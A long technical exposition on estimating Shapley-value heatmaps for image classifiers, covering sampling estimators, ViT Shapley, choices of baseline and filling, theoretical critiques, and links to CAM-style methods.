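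A small sample gives unstable heatmaps. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) ran KernelSHAP twice on the same vision transformer, which used 32-pixel patches, with 500 masked versions of each image per run. The overlap between the ten highest-ranked patches in each run was 0.211 (shared patches divided by all patches in either list), so the two lists had only three or four patches in common. Two random lists of ten would share about two, since a 224-pixel image has 49 such patches.

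### Pairing each subset with its complement

The regression becomes much more accurate when we also run the classifier on the complement of each subset we draw, meaning the regions the subset leaves out. Researchers adopted this paired sampling because it worked, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why.

The value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part. The odd part is half the difference between the output for a subset and the output for its complement, and the even part is half their sum. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Paired sampling separates the two parts in the regression, so the even part no longer affects the estimates.

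In the cat example, this discards whether the classifier needs both the ear and the tail or only one of them. The original classifier needs only one, so it outputs 1 when only the ear is visible and also outputs 1 for the complement, which contains the tail. A classifier that needs both outputs 0 in each case. The difference between the two outputs is zero for either classifier, and their odd parts also match for every other subset, so they have the same Shapley values, ½, ½ and 0.

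Paired sampling isn't guaranteed to help, because it leaves the regression with half as many independent observations, but in Fumagalli and colleagues' experiments the unpaired versions did worse on every dataset.

### Splitting the image into a hierarchy

We can also save runs by limiting the orders in which regions can join. Suppose we divide an image into two halves and require all of one half to join before any of the other. Each half's credit is then the average of its gain with the other half absent and its gain with the other half present. We can divide each half again and share its credit in the same way. Game theorists call the result the Owen value.

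Owen values have the same sum as Shapley values, but they depend on how we divide the image, so interchangeable regions can get different values. Suppose an ear, a tail and whiskers are each enough for the classifier to output "cat". Their Shapley values are ⅓ each. If the first split puts the ear and whiskers on one side and the tail on the other, the tail's Owen value is ½, and the ear and whiskers get ¼ each.

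*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) shows that calculating Owen values for a balanced hierarchy with *d* levels of splits takes on the order of 4ᵈ runs of the classifier. Reaching single pixels in a 224-pixel photograph takes 16 levels, or about 4 billion runs. SHAP's Partition Explainer avoids this by limiting the number of runs. It starts with the whole image and repeatedly splits whichever part has the highest total value. When it reaches the limit, it divides the credit for each unsplit part equally among that part's pixels. A part in which strong evidence for the class cancels strong evidence against it has a low total, so the explainer may never split it.

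The Partition Explainer cuts each rectangle in half along its longer side, wherever the objects happen to be. A cut through a cat's head can leave the ears in different branches, and isolating each of them then takes many more splits. Rashid and colleagues' ShapBPT builds the hierarchy from the image instead. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring areas with the lowest value of

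(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

where all three quantities refer to the merged area. Areas of uniform colour merge first, so later splits tend to follow the outlines of objects. Rashid and colleagues found that this usually located objects with fewer runs than rectangular splits, using budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000. The method relies on pixels of similar colour having similar Shapley values. That seems reasonable for a parachute against the sky, but less so for a camouflaged animal.

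Rashid and colleagues call their results "Shapley values" for short. The Owen value can differ from the Shapley value even when both are computed exactly, so a reader comparing two SHAP heatmaps needs to know which value each one shows.

### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP uses gradients instead of removing regions. It picks a baseline image, such as a black square or a random photograph, and a random point on the straight path between the baseline and the photograph being explained. It computes the gradient of the class score at that point and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. The heatmap is the average of these products over many random draws. SHAP's own version, the Gradient Explainer, uses 20 samples by default in Rashid and colleagues' comparison, so it is much faster than KernelSHAP.

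Averaging gradients along a path avoids the zero gradients in the photograph with two views of a dog, where the score was 10 × min(*a* + *b*, 1). If we raise *a* and *b* together steadily from 0 to 1, the gradient for each view is 10 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 5 for each view, which matches the Shapley values.

The two methods can disagree because GradientSHAP estimates a related quantity that depends on how the score changes along the path. Suppose the score is *a* × *b*², with both inputs equal to 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. The score is 1 when both are present and 0 when either is missing, so the Shapley values are both ½. At a point *x* along the path, the gradient is *x*² for *a* and 2*x*² for *b*, so the averages GradientSHAP estimates are ⅓ and ⅔.

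### ViT Shapley

Covert and colleagues developed ViT Shapley to estimate the Shapley values of all 196 patches of a vision transformer in a single run. It requires training two additional networks, a surrogate that can classify incomplete images and an explainer that outputs the heatmap.

The surrogate starts as a copy of the original classifier. To hide a patch, Covert and colleagues mask attention to it in every layer by setting its raw attention score to a very large negative number before softmax. This has the same effect as removing the patch.

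Covert and colleagues then fine-tune the copy on incomplete images. For each training photograph, they randomly choose how many patches to show, and then which ones. They train this surrogate to match the probabilities that the original classifier gives for the complete photograph. Because the surrogate receives only the visible patches, its best possible output is the original's average prediction over all images that share those patches. This average is the ideal output that Lundberg and Lee defined, and the surrogate learns to approximate it.

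Fine-tuning mattered more than how the patches were hidden. Without it, most removal methods barely changed the predictions when less than a quarter of the patches were hidden, but with more hidden, the models' outputs moved away from the original predictions. After fine-tuning, masking attention and setting the patches to zero worked about equally well.

The explainer is another vision transformer. It starts from the surrogate's weights, has some extra layers at the end, and outputs one number per patch for every class. Its training loss is the squared error from KernelSHAP's regression, averaged over photographs, classes and random subsets:

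*L* = average of [*v*(*S*) − *v*(empty) − Σ φᵢ over the patches in *S*]²

Here *v* is the surrogate's probability for the class, and KernelSHAP's weights determine how often each subset size occurs. Before computing the loss, Covert and colleagues add the same amount to every patch's number so that the numbers sum to the total that efficiency requires. The training uses no correct Shapley values, and it needs only 32 subsets of a photograph at a time because the explainer learns patterns that many photographs share.

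Covert and colleagues proved that lowering this loss brings the estimates closer to the true values. If *L*\* is the loss that the exact Shapley values would have, the average distance between the estimated and exact heatmaps is at most

√[2*H* × (*L* − *L*\*)]

where *H* = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/195, or about 5.85 for 196 patches. The distance is the square root of the summed squared errors over all patches. If the explainer's loss were 0.01 above the minimum, the bound would be 0.34.

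The bound justifies the training method but can't show how accurate a trained explainer is, because nobody knows *L*\*. *L*\* isn't zero, since even exact Shapley values don't fit every subset. In the cat example, they miss the output by ½ for four of the six subsets. The bound also applies only to the average over many photographs, so the heatmap for an unusual photograph could be much less accurate.

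To measure ViT Shapley's actual error, Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on 100 photographs until its estimates converged. With paired sampling, this took 30 minutes to two hours per photograph, or roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million runs of the classifier. ViT Shapley's values, which took about 10 milliseconds to compute, had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the converged estimates for the correct class and nearly 0.7 on average for the other classes. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 runs to match this accuracy, or about 40,000 with paired sampling.

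That time excludes training the explainer, which took about 19 hours for a set of ten ImageNet classes and 60 hours for a collection of X-rays, on two graphics cards. At the speed of Covert and colleagues' KernelSHAP tests, 40,000 runs for one photograph take about four minutes, so 19 hours of training saves time overall after roughly 300 photographs. For a handful of photographs, KernelSHAP is simpler and, given enough time, more accurate.

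Other papers have adopted trained explainers. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* uses one for models that answer questions about images, with parts of the question and parts of the image as players. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* trains its explainer directly on KernelSHAP heatmaps. It suggests that a trained model may average out the noise in individual heatmaps, which would help because the paper's repeated KernelSHAP runs agreed so little.

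### Faster estimators from 2026

Recent estimators that need no training are designed to get more information from each run. Most replace KernelSHAP's simple sum with a richer model of the value function, whose Shapley values are easy to calculate. Fumagalli and colleagues compared several of these estimators on a vision transformer that classified ImageNet photographs, each divided into a four-by-four grid of regions. They gave each estimator 1,705 runs and calculated the exact Shapley values from all 65,536 subsets of the regions.

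| Estimator | How it works | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Averages gains over random orders | 12 |
| PolySHAP | Adds terms for pairs and triples of regions | 3.8 |
| LeverageSHAP | Improves KernelSHAP's choice of subsets | 3.5 |
| OddSHAP | Adds only terms that affect Shapley values | 1.3 |
| RegressionMSR | Fits decision trees, then corrects their errors | 1.0 |

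OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, had the best average rank over eight tasks. Its lead was clearest on tabular data with 30 to 101 players. For the vision transformer, it was about as accurate as RegressionMSR.

These estimators choose their subsets without regard to earlier results. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses those results to choose one pair at a time, each a subset and its complement. It keeps a statistical model of the value function, including the uncertainty of each prediction, and next tests the pair that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. Over 14 tasks, it matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the runs. It is also 233 to 1,634 times faster than an earlier adaptive method, which took up to 23 hours for 2,048 runs.

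Choosing subsets this carefully still takes time, so it is worthwhile only when the classifier is slow. Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG gave more accurate values than its competitors in the same total time if each run of the classifier took at least 0.1 seconds. At 0.01 seconds per run, OddSHAP was faster. Covert and colleagues' vision transformer took about 0.006 seconds per run, so ShapleyOG would probably be slower there.

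The image tests in both papers had only 14 to 16 regions, few enough to calculate the exact values for comparison. Rundel and colleagues also ran ShapleyOG on a non-image task with 1,024 players, so it can handle 196 patches. No one yet knows how accurate ShapleyOG or OddSHAP would be on a full grid of patches. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions among five or more regions matter much more in neural networks than in decision trees, and these interactions are hard to capture with few runs.

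## Where Shapley attributions mislead

Shapley values can mislead even when they are computed exactly. They depend on what replaces the removed image regions, and people often use them to answer questions that dividing the classifier's score among regions can't answer. Estimating the values adds further error.

### One photograph, three sets of values

Suppose each photograph has two regions, A and B, and a classifier uses only A. It outputs 1 ("killer whale") if A is black and 0 otherwise. Half of all photographs show a whale at sea, with A black and B blue. The other half show a meadow, with both regions green. The table gives the classifier's average output for a whale photograph under three ways of filling absent regions.

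| Filling | Nothing visible | Only A | Only B | Both | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Content from a random photograph | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Content that fits the visible region | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

The third row differs from the second because a blue B occurs only with a whale, so only black content fits above it.

The uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer one row over another, because it assumes a fixed value function. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the variety of possible value functions makes the usual appeal to uniqueness meaningless.

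When hidden pixels are filled with black, a black whale gets a Shapley value of zero even if the classifier uses nothing else, because replacing black with black changes nothing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same problem in a real convolutional network, using integrated gradients. Like GradientSHAP, that method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which is zero for black pixels when the baseline is black. The heatmap for a killer whale therefore left out the black parts of its body.

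A baseline of any other single colour has the same weakness, and so does a blurred baseline in large smooth areas such as a black flank. The article also tries a baseline in which every pixel differs as much as possible from the original. This avoids the weakness, but the baseline still contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it hardly represents absence.

### Random filling and plausible filling

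Filling absent regions from many random photographs, instead of with one colour, removes the bias against regions of that colour. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls the resulting Shapley values interventional. It calls the values observational if the fillings are chosen to fit the visible regions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, interventional values are suited to studying how the model works, and observational values to studying how well a feature predicts the output in real data.

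Random filling creates unrealistic images, such as a whale in a meadow. A classifier's output for such images may have little to do with its output for real ones. Black filling has the same drawback, and led ResNet-50 to classify a flatworm as a "crossword puzzle". *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) warns that such artefacts can strongly affect Shapley values. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that even a model that classifies every real input correctly can get misleading Shapley values if it behaves oddly on other inputs.

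Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often random filling produces wrong explanations in artificial data with 20 numbers per data point. In ordinary points, all 20 were noisy copies of the same value, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five were copies of the opposite value. A detector learned to separate the two kinds perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the first five numbers the five largest Shapley values. With random filling, the explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Random filling mixed zeros with ones, which created new outliers during the calculation.

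Plausible fillings produced far fewer errors. However, Frye and colleagues had generated the data themselves, so they could draw the fillings from its exact distribution, which nobody can do for photographs.

Interventional values can also hide a bias. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further to depend less on the person's sex. The two versions agreed on 98.5% of the data. The interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the observational values stayed similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that the interventional values hid a remaining bias. The zero correctly reflects that the changed network barely used the entry for sex, but a person checking for discrimination would also want to know that other entries could take its place.

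Plausible filling can instead credit a region that the classifier ignores. In the whale example, B gets ¼ only because the sea predicts a whale. Sundararajan and Najmi give a similar example with two numbers, *x* and *y*, and a model that outputs *y*² and never uses *x*. In their data, *x* = 5 occurs only together with *y* = 5, and the average output is about 2.5. Learning that either number is 5 raises the expected output to 25, so the two share the 22.5 increase equally, and *x* gets 11.25.

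Features that a model does not use can also get Shapley credit when the data are real. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression. It used only three of ten measurements, but the other seven still got non-zero observational Shapley values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a mortality model that did not use body mass index. The index still got a high value because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

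Plausible filling can make a heatmap credit details that an image classifier ignored. In the horse photographs with copyright marks, the older model depended on the mark, while the deep network largely ignored it. With plausible filling, the mark could get credit in both models, because a picture with that mark usually shows a horse. Random filling would give the mark almost no credit in the deep network, so it is better for testing whether a classifier relies on a suspicious detail. Plausible filling is better for finding which visible parts of a photograph predict the classifier's output.

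Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22". They add that observational values depend on how many redundant features we include. If the output depends only on feature B, B gets all the credit. If we also include an exact copy of B, each gets half, and with nine copies B gets a tenth. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, so filling in missing pixels plausibly can spread the credit for a small decisive detail over its surroundings.

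Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline. They prove that the values it gives are the only ones that satisfy a slightly longer list of properties, stated for the model rather than the value function. A feature the model never uses always gets zero under this method. But someone still has to choose the baseline, and with a black baseline the whale also gets zero.

### What one number per region hides

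In the cat classifier from the previous section, the ear and the tail each get a Shapley value of ½, whether either part is enough or the classifier needs both. We therefore can't predict from these values what happens if we hide the tail. The output stays at 1 in the first case and falls to 0 in the second.

An interaction index assigns an additional number to each pair of regions. Sumiyasu and colleagues compute it by treating the pair as a single region and finding its Shapley value. They then subtract the Shapley value each region would have if the other were always absent.

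| Classifier needs | Ear and tail as one region | Ear, with no tail | Tail, with no ear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear or tail | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ear and tail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A negative interaction means that the regions duplicate each other's evidence, and a positive one means that they work better together.

Choosing regions by their individual Shapley values ignores interactions and can select the wrong group. Sumiyasu and colleagues trained a network on images of four handwritten digits to add the digits, counting repeated digits once. For an image containing 6, 6, 2 and 1, the answer is 9. If hidden digits add nothing, the two sixes split the credit for 6, so their Shapley values are 3 each, while the 2 has a value of 2 and the 1 has a value of 1. The two sixes have the highest values but together give only 6, whereas a six and the 2 give 8.

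Sumiyasu and colleagues' method, MoXI, starts with an empty image and repeatedly adds the patch that most increases the classifier's confidence, given the patches already visible. They tested it on 1,000 photographs that a small vision transformer had classified correctly. With only about eight patches visible, or 4% of the image, the transformer classified 90% of the photographs correctly when MoXI chose the patches and 25% when they were chosen by their Shapley values. MoXI's patches often included some background, such as the sea around a duck, while those chosen by Shapley value were mostly on the object.

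The comparison favours MoXI because it chooses patches by nearly the same measure that the test uses. The Shapley values were also rough estimates from 200 sampled subsets. Still, the patches with the highest individual values need not form the best group.

Interaction indices are harder to display than Shapley values. A photograph divided into 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and about 1.2 million groups of three, which don't fit on one heatmap. Adding the indices to the Shapley values can also give the wrong total. If a classifier scores 1 when an image contains an ear or a tail, each gets a Shapley value of ½ and their interaction is −1, so the sum is 0 instead of 1. Another convention, the Shapley–Taylor index, assigns each region the score it adds to an empty image and assigns the rest to pairs. The ear and the tail then get 1 each and the pair gets −1, which sums to 1.

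*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a simpler warning sign, the Shapley residual, which measures how far a region is from adding the same amount to every set of other regions. If the residual is zero, the region's single Shapley value fully describes its contribution. For interventional values, a large residual means that the region interacts with others. But the residuals for "ear or tail" are the negatives of those for "ear and tail", so their size alone can't distinguish the two classifiers.

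Kumar and colleagues object more generally that dividing the output equally can be uninformative when features multiply. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero. If their values are 100 and 0.01, the output is 1 and Shapley attribution credits each feature with ½. This equal split doesn't show which feature is unusually large, though it is defensible because replacing either feature with its average brings the output to zero.

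### High values for logically irrelevant features

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example in which the feature with the largest Shapley value is logically irrelevant to the output. A feature is logically relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take, and which no longer guarantees it if any feature is removed from the set.

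Their example uses four yes-or-no features, which we can picture as lamps on a panel. A classifier outputs 1 ("fault") if the fourth lamp is lit and exactly one of the first three is dark. In our photograph all four lamps are lit, so the output is 0. The only minimal sufficient reason for this output is that the first three are lit, which rules out a fault whether or not the fourth is lit. Switching off any one of the first three would change the output to 1, but switching off only the fourth would leave it at 0.

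We compute the fourth lamp's Shapley value by treating all 16 combinations of lamps as equally likely and averaging the output over the hidden lamps.

| Number of the first three lamps visible | Average output with the fourth hidden | Average output with the fourth visible | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth lamp is equally likely to join first, second, third or last, so its value is the average of the four gains, 11/64 or about 0.17. The other three lamps get about −0.12 each. The only irrelevant feature therefore has the largest absolute value.

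Shapley values can also give no credit to a feature that matters. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a function in which one feature is a switch that selects which of two others determines the output. When all three features are 1, the switch gets a Shapley value of zero, although it belongs to a minimal sufficient reason (a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output).

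Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. But each function has 16 possible inputs, and the error occurred in no more than about 10% of all function-input pairs. An irrelevant feature had the largest value of all in 1.9% of the functions. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up.

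The example rules out reading the largest Shapley value as the reason for the output, but Marques-Silva and Huang go too far in concluding that Shapley values are fundamentally unsuitable for explanation. If we know nothing about the first three lamps, seeing that the fourth is lit makes a fault more likely, and its positive value correctly reflects that. They reply that the sign doesn't help, because the fourth lamp plays no part in keeping the output at 0 or in any minimal change that would make it 1. This is true, but it concerns logical relevance, which Shapley's four properties don't guarantee that the values measure.

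Later work changes the value function to avoid the problem. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) bases it on sufficient reasons instead of average outputs. If the value function is 1 when the visible features guarantee the output and 0 otherwise, the first three lamps get ⅓ each and the fourth gets 0. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* had already suggested ranking features by how often they appear in minimal sufficient reasons, with more weight for smaller sets.

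Both ideas are difficult to apply to photographs. To prove that a few patches guarantee the class "cat", we would have to consider everything the other patches could contain, including a much larger dog. Few small sets of patches would guarantee the class under that condition. The sets that Shitole and colleagues found only had to be sufficient when the rest of the photograph was blurred or otherwise hidden, so they don't provide the guarantee this value function needs.

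### The impossibility theorem

Kumar and colleagues describe a model that scores people using a single input, *x*. The score is 2 − (*x* − 1)², and *x* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average score is 0. A person with *x* = 1 gets a score of 2, which is 2 above the average, so the Shapley value of *x* is 2. The person might conclude that increasing *x* would raise the score, but any change from 1 lowers it.

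Suppose a second model gives a score of 2*x*. It also outputs 2 at *x* = 1 and its score also averages 0, so the Shapley value is again 2. In this model, increasing *x* does increase the score. Nobody can tell from the Shapley value which model produced it.

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) turned this kind of ambiguity into a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They assume two properties of the attribution method:

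- Completeness: this is another name for Shapley's efficiency property.
- Linearity: if the model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

They also assume that the possible models are varied enough that two of them can have the same attributions but behave differently near the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't. In a linear model, the Shapley value of a feature *x* is its weight times the difference between *x* and its average, so we can work out from the value whether increasing *x* raises the output.

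Suppose we use the attributions to decide whether making a region slightly brighter would raise the class score. Under these assumptions, a rule that is guaranteed to be right at least 80% of the time when the score would rise can't be guaranteed to be right more than 20% of the time when the score wouldn't. Ignoring the heatmap and answering "yes" at random 80% of the time would do equally well.

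The theorem shows that SHAP and integrated gradients values alone can't guarantee better-than-random answers to three common questions: how the output responds to small changes, which changes would produce a different decision, and whether a model is sensitive to a spurious feature such as a copyright mark. Computing the values more accurately doesn't help, because exact values have the same limitation.

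The theorem is about the worst case, so Shapley values may still be useful clues for a particular trained network. They also still divide the output in the way they are defined to. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, whose values generally don't add up to the score, but this is no evidence that Grad-CAM answers these questions better. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. For instance, to find out whether a classifier relies on a copyright mark, we can erase the mark and see whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

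### Errors in practice

Shapley heatmaps usually show estimates, and random error can create convincing patterns. Suppose all 196 patches have a true Shapley value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest estimate will be about 0.027, and rescaling will make that patch as bright as the most important patch in a heatmap of real effects. Small differences between patches are also unreliable. If two patches have true values of 0.02 and 0.01, the same error will put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Running the estimator twice with different random samples shows which bright patches persist, but if the method of removing patches is flawed, both runs will repeat its errors.

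In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's feature rankings with exact ones for 3,200 inputs to small decision-tree classifiers. The complete rankings matched in only 3.5% of cases. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order is enough to prevent a match, but about 30% of the rankings had more than eight such pairs. The classifiers had only six to ten features, which form at most 1,024 subsets, so sampling too few subsets probably wasn't the only cause.

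Evidence for and against the class can cancel within one superpixel, as in the Partition Explainer, and the heatmap then shows neither. A superpixel that follows an object's outline can also get too little credit for that outline. Filling a bird-shaped region with grey leaves a grey silhouette that a classifier relying mainly on shape may still recognise as a bird. Square patches preserve less of the shape, but they are more likely to cut through an eye or a wheel. Repeating the calculation with a different segmentation shows whether a result depends on where the region boundaries fall.

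A heatmap computed with a surrogate may explain the surrogate rather than the original classifier. Frye and colleagues proposed training a surrogate like ViT Shapley's to compute observational values without generating any fillings. Such a surrogate has the same problem as plausible filling. Given only water, it can learn to output "killer whale" because whale photographs contain water, even if water has no effect on the original classifier. The heatmap then gives the water credit. The two models could still agree on every complete photograph, so comparing them on complete photographs wouldn't reveal the problem. A direct check is to change the water in the photograph and run the original classifier again.

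## Mathematical links between the three methods

The players in Shapley attribution can be units inside the network instead of regions of the photograph. With that choice, some of the heatmaps that need less computation are also Shapley values, exactly or approximately.

### HiResCAM as a Shapley value

Suppose a single linear layer follows the last feature maps. Let the players be the locations in those maps, let the payoff (the output of the value function) be the class score, and give an absent location a response of zero in every map. With only the locations in *S* present, the payoff is

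*v*(*S*) = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ(*p*) *A*ₖ(*p*), summed over the locations *p* in *S*

When location *p* joins, the score changes by Σₖ *w*ₖ(*p*) *A*ₖ(*p*), whichever locations joined before it. The Shapley value of *p* is the average of this change over all orders, so it equals the same sum of weights times responses. This sum is also the value HiResCAM gives *p* before clipping. Draelos and Carin proved that these values add up to the score minus the constant *b*, which is the efficiency property of this game.

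In the four-cell example, the score goes from 0 to 8 to 4 if the top left cell is added first, and from 0 to −4 to 4 if the bottom left cell is. In both orders the top left cell contributes 8 and the bottom left cell −4, so these are their Shapley values, and they add up to the score of 4. Grad-CAM gives each cell a value of 1, for a total of 2. When the bottom left cell had a weight of zero, Grad-CAM still gave it as much heat as the top left cell, which violates the null player property. If average pooling comes before the linear layer, unclipped Grad-CAM equals HiResCAM, so it also gives the Shapley values.

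The result depends on setting absent responses to zero. If an absent cell takes the map's average instead (1 in this example), each Shapley value becomes the weight times (response − 1), and the four values are 4, 0, −2 and 0.

### Approximating the game with gradients

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, extends this link to networks with several layers after the chosen feature maps. Exact values would require running those layers on every subset of locations. Cai replaces the payoff with a first-order approximation, which assumes that the gradients at the complete feature maps stay the same however many locations are missing:

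*v*(*S*) ≈ *v*(all) − the sum of gradient × response over the absent locations

Each location again contributes the same amount, its gradients times its responses, regardless of the order in which locations are added. HiResCAM therefore gives the exact Shapley values of the approximate game, using one forward and one backward pass. Grad-CAM uses the same approximation but averages the gradients over each map, so its results are generally no longer Shapley values. Cai defends the averaging by arguing that gradients can be noisy, while the feature maps reliably preserve the layout of the image.

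The approximate game can be very different from the real one. For the photograph with two views of a dog, the gradients are zero, so the approximation gives each view 0 instead of 5. The approximation can also give too much credit. If the payoff is *a* × *b*, and *a* and *b* are both 1, their Shapley values are ½ each, but gradient × response gives 1 each.

Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds a second-order term. Let *x* be the list of all responses and *x*ₚ the same list with every response outside location *p* set to zero. The value of location *p* is then

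gradient · *x*ₚ − ½ *x*ᵀ*Hx*ₚ

where *H*, the Hessian, contains the rates at which each gradient changes as each response changes. For *a* × *b*, the new term subtracts ½ from each value and gives the correct answer. It doesn't help with the two dogs, because the Hessian is also zero there.

The same limitation affects many convolutional networks, whose layers only multiply by fixed weights, add, take maxima and set negative values to zero. The class score is then piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero within each piece. For VGG and ResNet, the second-order term therefore comes entirely from Cai's choice of payoff, which is the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability.

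Cai chose this payoff because the class score and the probability each have a weakness. A heatmap for the class score can also highlight a second object, as when the "tiger cat" map for ResNet-18 highlighted a boxer dog. Using the probability subtracts the other classes' heatmaps:

probability heatmap = *p*꜀ × Σ *p*ⱼ × (heatmap for *c* − heatmap for *j*)

where *p*꜀ is the probability of the chosen class *c* and the sum covers every other class *j*. If the network is almost certain of *c*, all the other probabilities are close to zero and the heatmap fades away. This happened with a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Adding the class score keeps the heatmap visible.

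ShapleyCAM needs only the product of the Hessian and the responses, which takes one extra backward pass. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, it took 40 minutes, compared with 30 for Grad-CAM and more than 32 hours for Score-CAM. But like Grad-CAM, it averages its weights over each feature map, so its values generally aren't Shapley values, even for the approximate game. The variant ShapleyCAM-H skips this averaging.

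The second-order term made little difference in convolutional networks. Cai multiplied each photograph by its heatmap and measured how much the class probability fell. For ResNet-18, the average fall was 18.73% with Grad-CAM and 18.71% with ShapleyCAM. When the payoff was the class score alone, Grad-CAM's average fall was 30.20%, so the choice of payoff mattered far more. The smaller falls may partly reflect larger heatmaps, which leave more of the photograph visible.

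The approximation did much worse in Swin-T when Cai took the heatmap from just before the last block's attention step. Weighting the feature maps at random gave an average fall of 70.4%, compared with 74.7% for ShapleyCAM, 86.0% for Grad-CAM and 89.6% for HiResCAM, so all three did worse than random. Cai suggests that attention is too complex for such simple approximations.

### Feature maps or locations as players

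Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, treat whole feature maps as the players. They remove a map by setting it to zero, and the payoff is the class score. Their method, LIFT-CAM, weights each map in the heatmap by its estimated Shapley value instead of Grad-CAM's average gradient. It gets the estimates from DeepLIFT, which compares each response with a reference value, here zero, and passes the differences back through the network in a single pass. The estimates are exact if the layers after the feature maps are linear, as in ResNet.

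Jung and Oh point out that Ablation-CAM can be seen as a cruder estimate of the same values, because it measures only what each map adds when all the others are present. When the two views of the dog activate separate maps, LIFT-CAM gives each map a weight of 5 instead of Ablation-CAM's zero.

But weighting the maps by their exact Shapley values doesn't produce Shapley values for the locations. In the earlier example with an ear map and a wheel map, the maps contribute 3 and −2 to the dog score of 1. LIFT-CAM multiplies the maps by these numbers and adds the results, which gives 12, 6, −4 and −12 before clipping. The true contributions of the four locations are 2, 1, −0.5 and −1.5. LIFT-CAM counts the strength of each map twice, once in the weight and once in the map itself. Like Grad-CAM, it gives both left cells in the four-cell example the same value.

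In *Shap-CAM*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat the locations in the feature maps as the players and the class probability as the payoff. They wanted to avoid gradients, citing work in which researchers fine-tuned networks to change gradient-based heatmaps drastically with little change in accuracy. Shap-CAM estimates the Shapley values by sampling orders in which to add the locations. For a 7 × 7 grid, 100 orders require about 4,900 runs of the layers after the feature maps.

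Shap-CAM fills absent locations with the feature map's average. If each map uses its own average and the network ends in average pooling, filling in every location leaves the pooled averages unchanged. The class probability is then the same whether every location is absent or present, so efficiency requires the Shapley values to add up to zero. Such a heatmap shows which locations favour the class more than the average location does, but it doesn't divide up the probability.

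| Method | Players | Absent players | Payoff | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Locations | Zero | Class score | First-order approximation, one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Locations | Zero | Class score | The same, then averages the gradients |
| ShapleyCAM | Locations | Zero | Class score plus log probability | Second-order approximation, two backward passes, then averages the weights |
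| LIFT-CAM | Feature maps | Zero | Class score | DeepLIFT, one backward pass |
| Shap-CAM | Locations | Map's average | Class probability | Sampled orders, many runs |

### Attention flow as a Shapley value

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) gives a similar result for transformers. Its theorem applies to attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes, but not to attention rollout.

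Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat the tokens of one layer as players in a game, where the payoff for a set of tokens is the total flow through them. They calculate the maximum flow once, for the whole network. They argue that blocking one token doesn't change the flow through the others, because tokens in the same layer aren't connected to each other. Each token then adds its own flow to any set it joins, so that flow is its Shapley value. The argument doesn't work for tokens in different layers, because blocking an early token reduces the flow that reaches later ones.

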